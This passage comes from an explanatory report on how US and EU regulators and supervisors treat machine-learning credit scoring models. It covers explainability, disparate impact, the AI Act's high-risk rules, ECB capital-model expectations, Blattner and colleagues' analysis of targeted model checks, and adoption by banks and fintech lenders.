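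Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, who asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". A week earlier, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

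US lenders already have to give refused applicants specific reasons, and the framework states that AI doesn't change banks' legal duties. The objection is stronger if it's about enforcement. A bank can send a notice with four plausible reasons that don't match what its model did, and an examiner would have to test the model to find out. The framework doesn't seem to direct examiners to do that.

Better Markets also says the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports this. Under the framework, examiners shouldn't require a bank to define a separate risk appetite for AI, but it also suggests that the board and senior management may establish one.

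### The end of the federal disparate impact test

Until July 2026, a lender could violate Regulation B without intending to discriminate. If a neutral-looking policy had a disproportionate effect on a protected group, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need and that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet it. This gave lenders a reason to search for alternative models and document the results.

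Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed this test. The bureau published the change on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, and now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or deliberately use a neutral-looking feature as a stand-in for one.

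In the FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation, the original XGBoost models approved a much smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of non-Hispanic white applicants. Under the old rule, a gap like this could have led to a claim that the lender should have used one of the fairer models the researchers found. The gap alone doesn't violate Regulation B under the new rule. A lender that picks features specifically to narrow the gap might even worry about being accused of favouring one group.

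The change probably weakens demand for tools that search for fairer models more than demand for models that a person can audit. To show that a feature isn't a deliberate proxy, a lender needs a record of why it included the feature and what the feature does in the model. Such a record is easy to provide for a scorecard with 15 characteristics but much harder for a boosted model with 652 features, especially if an algorithm picked them.

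Lenders also have reasons to keep testing for disparities. Cooley notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, may still allow disparate impact claims. A court could also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which applicants generally have five years to sue. A lender that stopped keeping records now could struggle to defend a model it used in 2026.

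### European rules

#### The AI Act

Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act's main requirements for these systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A system must also be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, but the Act doesn't require a readable model or specify a method of explanation.

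The credit scoring category covers individuals, so it excludes models that score only companies. According to the Act's recitals, systems that banks use to calculate their capital requirements shouldn't count as high-risk either. A bank could therefore have a boosted model for personal loans that must meet the high-risk duties, and another for capital requirements that falls under banking rules instead.

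The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring models, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Estonian law firm COBALT says the EU did this because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

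The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection law and the new Consumer Credit Directive already cover many refused borrowers, so Article 86 mainly fills gaps. For example, it might cover a self-employed person who applies for a business loan, which isn't consumer credit, and is refused by an employee partly because of an AI score.

It is less clear when this right starts to apply. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, while a lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

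It is also unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article for the European Central Bank (ECB). If it doesn't, a lender could avoid the high-risk duties by keeping its logistic regression scorecard, which would be a bigger incentive to use a simple model than any rule on explainability.

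#### Machine learning in capital models

The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area and must approve the models they use to calculate capital. In July 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide to these models, after banks asked for clarification. The ECB wants machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, confirms that a later update kept these expectations.

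The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, had already taken a similar position. In a 2021 discussion paper, it recommended that banks avoid complexity that doesn't significantly improve predictions and make sure their staff and management understand how the model works.

Both positions allow boosted models but require the bank to justify using them. Nykredit, where XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.003 in AUC, would struggle to do so. A lead of 0.015 to 0.02 on a large portfolio would be more convincing if it persisted on later loans.

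### Simple models or targeted checks

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows when a supervisor would do more harm than good by banning a complex model they can't follow.

In their theory, a lender builds a model to predict repayment as accurately as possible, while a regulator has slightly different aims and may, for example, care more about losses in a recession or gaps between racial groups. The regulator can't take in the whole model and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. It can set the coefficients of that summary, and the lender decides everything else.

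If the two sides want different predictions for the same borrowers, allowing a complex model and checking its summary is better for the regulator than requiring a simple model when:

error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

Each error is the smallest average squared error that a regression on a few variables can achieve. A complex model with a check is therefore better when such a regression fits the regulator's objection with less error than it fits credit risk.

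Suppose the regulator in the four-group example expects a recession to raise defaults by three percentage points among people with short credit files and wants the PDs to reflect this. The simple model and the summary can each use only one characteristic.

| Borrowers | Lender's own model | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using file length | Complex model, check on utilisation | Complex model, check on file length |
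|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long file | 2% | 2% | 6% | 3.5% | 2% |
| High utilisation, long file | 10% | 10% | 6% | 11.5% | 10% |
| Low utilisation, short file | 10% | 13% | 14% | 11.5% | 13% |
| High utilisation, short file | 12% | 15% | 14% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Average squared error against the ideal | 4.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 0 |

Requiring the simple model is worse for the regulator than not regulating, because the model ignores utilisation. A check on utilisation helps, but the lender spreads the increase over both long and short credit files. A check on file length captures the whole disagreement between the lender and the regulator.

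Both characteristics summarise the lender's own model equally well, so a regulator who wanted only the best general description would have no reason to choose file length. Blattner and colleagues call a summary chosen to reveal the disagreement "targeted" and one chosen for general accuracy "agnostic", which is the kind most explanation tools produce.

A simple model can still be the better choice. Suppose the regulator's ideal PDs for the four groups, in the order of the table, are 5%, 7%, 7% and 15%. Each of the lender's PDs is then three points above or below the regulator's, but these differences cancel out in any summary that uses one characteristic. The lender's model therefore passes either check unchanged, with an average squared error of 9, compared with 8.5 for the best simple model.

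The theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and can work out the right coefficients. It also assumes that the lender uses its remaining freedom only to predict accurately, not to hide anything. Real supervisors know less, and some lenders may be less cooperative.

#### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. Each check also used five variables. The lender approved anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85%, and the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants.

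| Model built by the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic check | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted check | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The complex model with a targeted check closed the gap and was still more accurate than the simple model. The researchers call the loss of predictive power small, but the check raised the error by 0.0097, which is more than half of the complex model's 0.0169 advantage.

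In a second test, the regulator cared about recession losses. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. The lender gave the bad economy a weight of 20% and the regulator gave it 100%. With the targeted check, the error in the bad economy was 0.156, compared with 0.178 for the unchecked model and 0.196 for the lender's simple model.

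Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator are both better off with a checked complex model than with a simple one. Their published figures for the recession test don't fully support this. With the lender's own weights, the average error is 0.123 for the simple model the lender would choose, 0.131 for the complex model with a targeted check, and 0.142 for the simple model the regulator would choose. The lender would therefore prefer the checked complex model only if the alternative were the regulator's simple model.

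The study also understates how well simple models can perform. A finished scorecard or an explainable boosting machine (EBM) would probably lose less accuracy than a five-variable linear regression. The results are good evidence against requiring extremely simple models, but they don't show that a complex model with a check would beat a well-built readable one.

The distinction between agnostic and targeted checks is still useful to supervisors. SR 26-2 refers generally to interpretability measures and the ECB expects models to be explainable, but neither specifies what the explanation should reveal. A supervisor worried about recessions could ask for the model's average PD, broken down by a few characteristics that predict who defaults in a downturn. This would be more useful than a list of the features that matter most in normal times.

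### What lenders use

Estimates of how common AI is in lending vary widely, mainly because surveys count different things. In March 2026, the ECB supervisor Pedro Machado said that more than 85% of large supervised banks used AI for some purpose, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites an EBA figure that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring in November 2024.

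Far fewer banks seem to have an AI credit scoring system in operation. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) included ten banks that used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the large banks that had reported such a system in production. That implies about 15 banks, or 14% of the 110 in the ECB's 2024 data.

| Share of banks | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 85% | Large supervised banks using AI for any purpose | March 2026 |
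| 54% | European banks using AI for credit scoring | November 2024 |
| About 14% | Large supervised banks with AI credit scoring in production | 2024 |

The second and third figures come from different groups of banks, and the EBA figure may include pilot projects or limited uses. Banks may also disagree about whether logistic regression is AI. None of the three figures measures how many loan decisions a complex model makes.

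#### Assisting people or deciding

The ten banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used models based on decision trees, and none used generative AI for credit scoring. The models supported human decisions, except for small retail loans, which the banks sometimes approved or refused automatically. No bank let a model keep learning once it was in use.

But human involvement can be minimal. Some banks counted a system as having a "human in the loop" if an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked. An applicant at such a bank would get an automated decision unless they complained.

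Most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reached decisions, while some could identify the risk factors but not the full process. The ECB found no shared understanding of what explainability means, so these answers are hard to compare. The ECB also didn't check the banks' answers. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

The banks reported more accurate predictions and fewer defaults but had trouble putting a financial value on these benefits. This fits the mixed research findings on what better models are worth. A bank that can't measure the gain will find it hard to show a supervisor that the gain justifies the complexity.

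#### Replacing, checking or improving the scorecard

The banks in the workshops tended to use AI alongside their older models, at least at first. They saw this as extra assurance that they could explain decisions. The bank can be more confident when the two models' results match, and staff can look at the application more closely when they differ.

A bank can also use a complex model as a challenger, which scores real applicants without affecting their loans. The bank later compares the model's predictions with the scorecard's. This carries little risk, but the test is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected using the scorecard would have repaid.

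Lenders can also use the complex model only to find features for a readable one. The ECB's workshop report doesn't say how many banks do this. The practice is easy to miss in a survey because the model that makes the decision may still be an ordinary logistic regression.

#### Banks and fintech lenders

Online lenders use more complex models and more automation than traditional banks. According to slides published by GLC Europe on how supervisors see the two groups, banks rely on scorecards, logistic regression and credit committees, while fintech lenders use tree-based models and neural networks, decide in minutes or less, and often involve people only in difficult cases. The fintech lenders' explanations are often limited or come from post hoc methods.

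Companies such as Nubank and Tala fit this generalisation. Tala, which lends to people without a traditional credit history, uses data from their phones, such as the type of device and how they use it. Its models inform decisions on approval, loan size, price and debt collection, according to a summary by the SME Finance Forum (2026). Tala reports a repayment rate of about 90%, but that figure doesn't show how much its models contribute to it.

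Established companies are adopting these methods too. The same summary reports that the credit bureau Experian has seen higher acceptance rates and less bad debt with XGBoost and similar models. RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025) reports that the OCC noted in December 2025 that some US banks were using sophisticated AI models to improve credit underwriting. Neither source gives a number that outsiders could check.

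Part of the difference between banks and fintech lenders probably comes from the loans they make. A lender that makes small, short loans sees results within months, so it can test a new model quickly and limit its losses if the model fails. A bank that makes 25-year mortgages has to wait longer for results and could lose more.

#### Approval and capital models

Complex models also seem to be more common in loan approvals than in capital calculations. Logistic regression remains the standard in PD modelling, which *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* attributes mainly to its interpretability. A euro area bank can change an approval model under its own controls, but has to satisfy the ECB before changing a capital model.

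Using one model for lending decisions and another for capital causes difficulties. For example, a boosted model might give an applicant a PD of 2%, which the bank uses to set the interest rate, while the logistic regression it uses for capital gives 4.2%. The bank has to hold capital based on the higher figure, so the loan may earn less than it expected. Capital rules also require banks to use their internal ratings in everyday lending, which limits how far the two models can diverge. A bank that wants the full benefit of a more accurate model therefore has a reason to seek approval to use it for capital, even if only for small retail loans at first.
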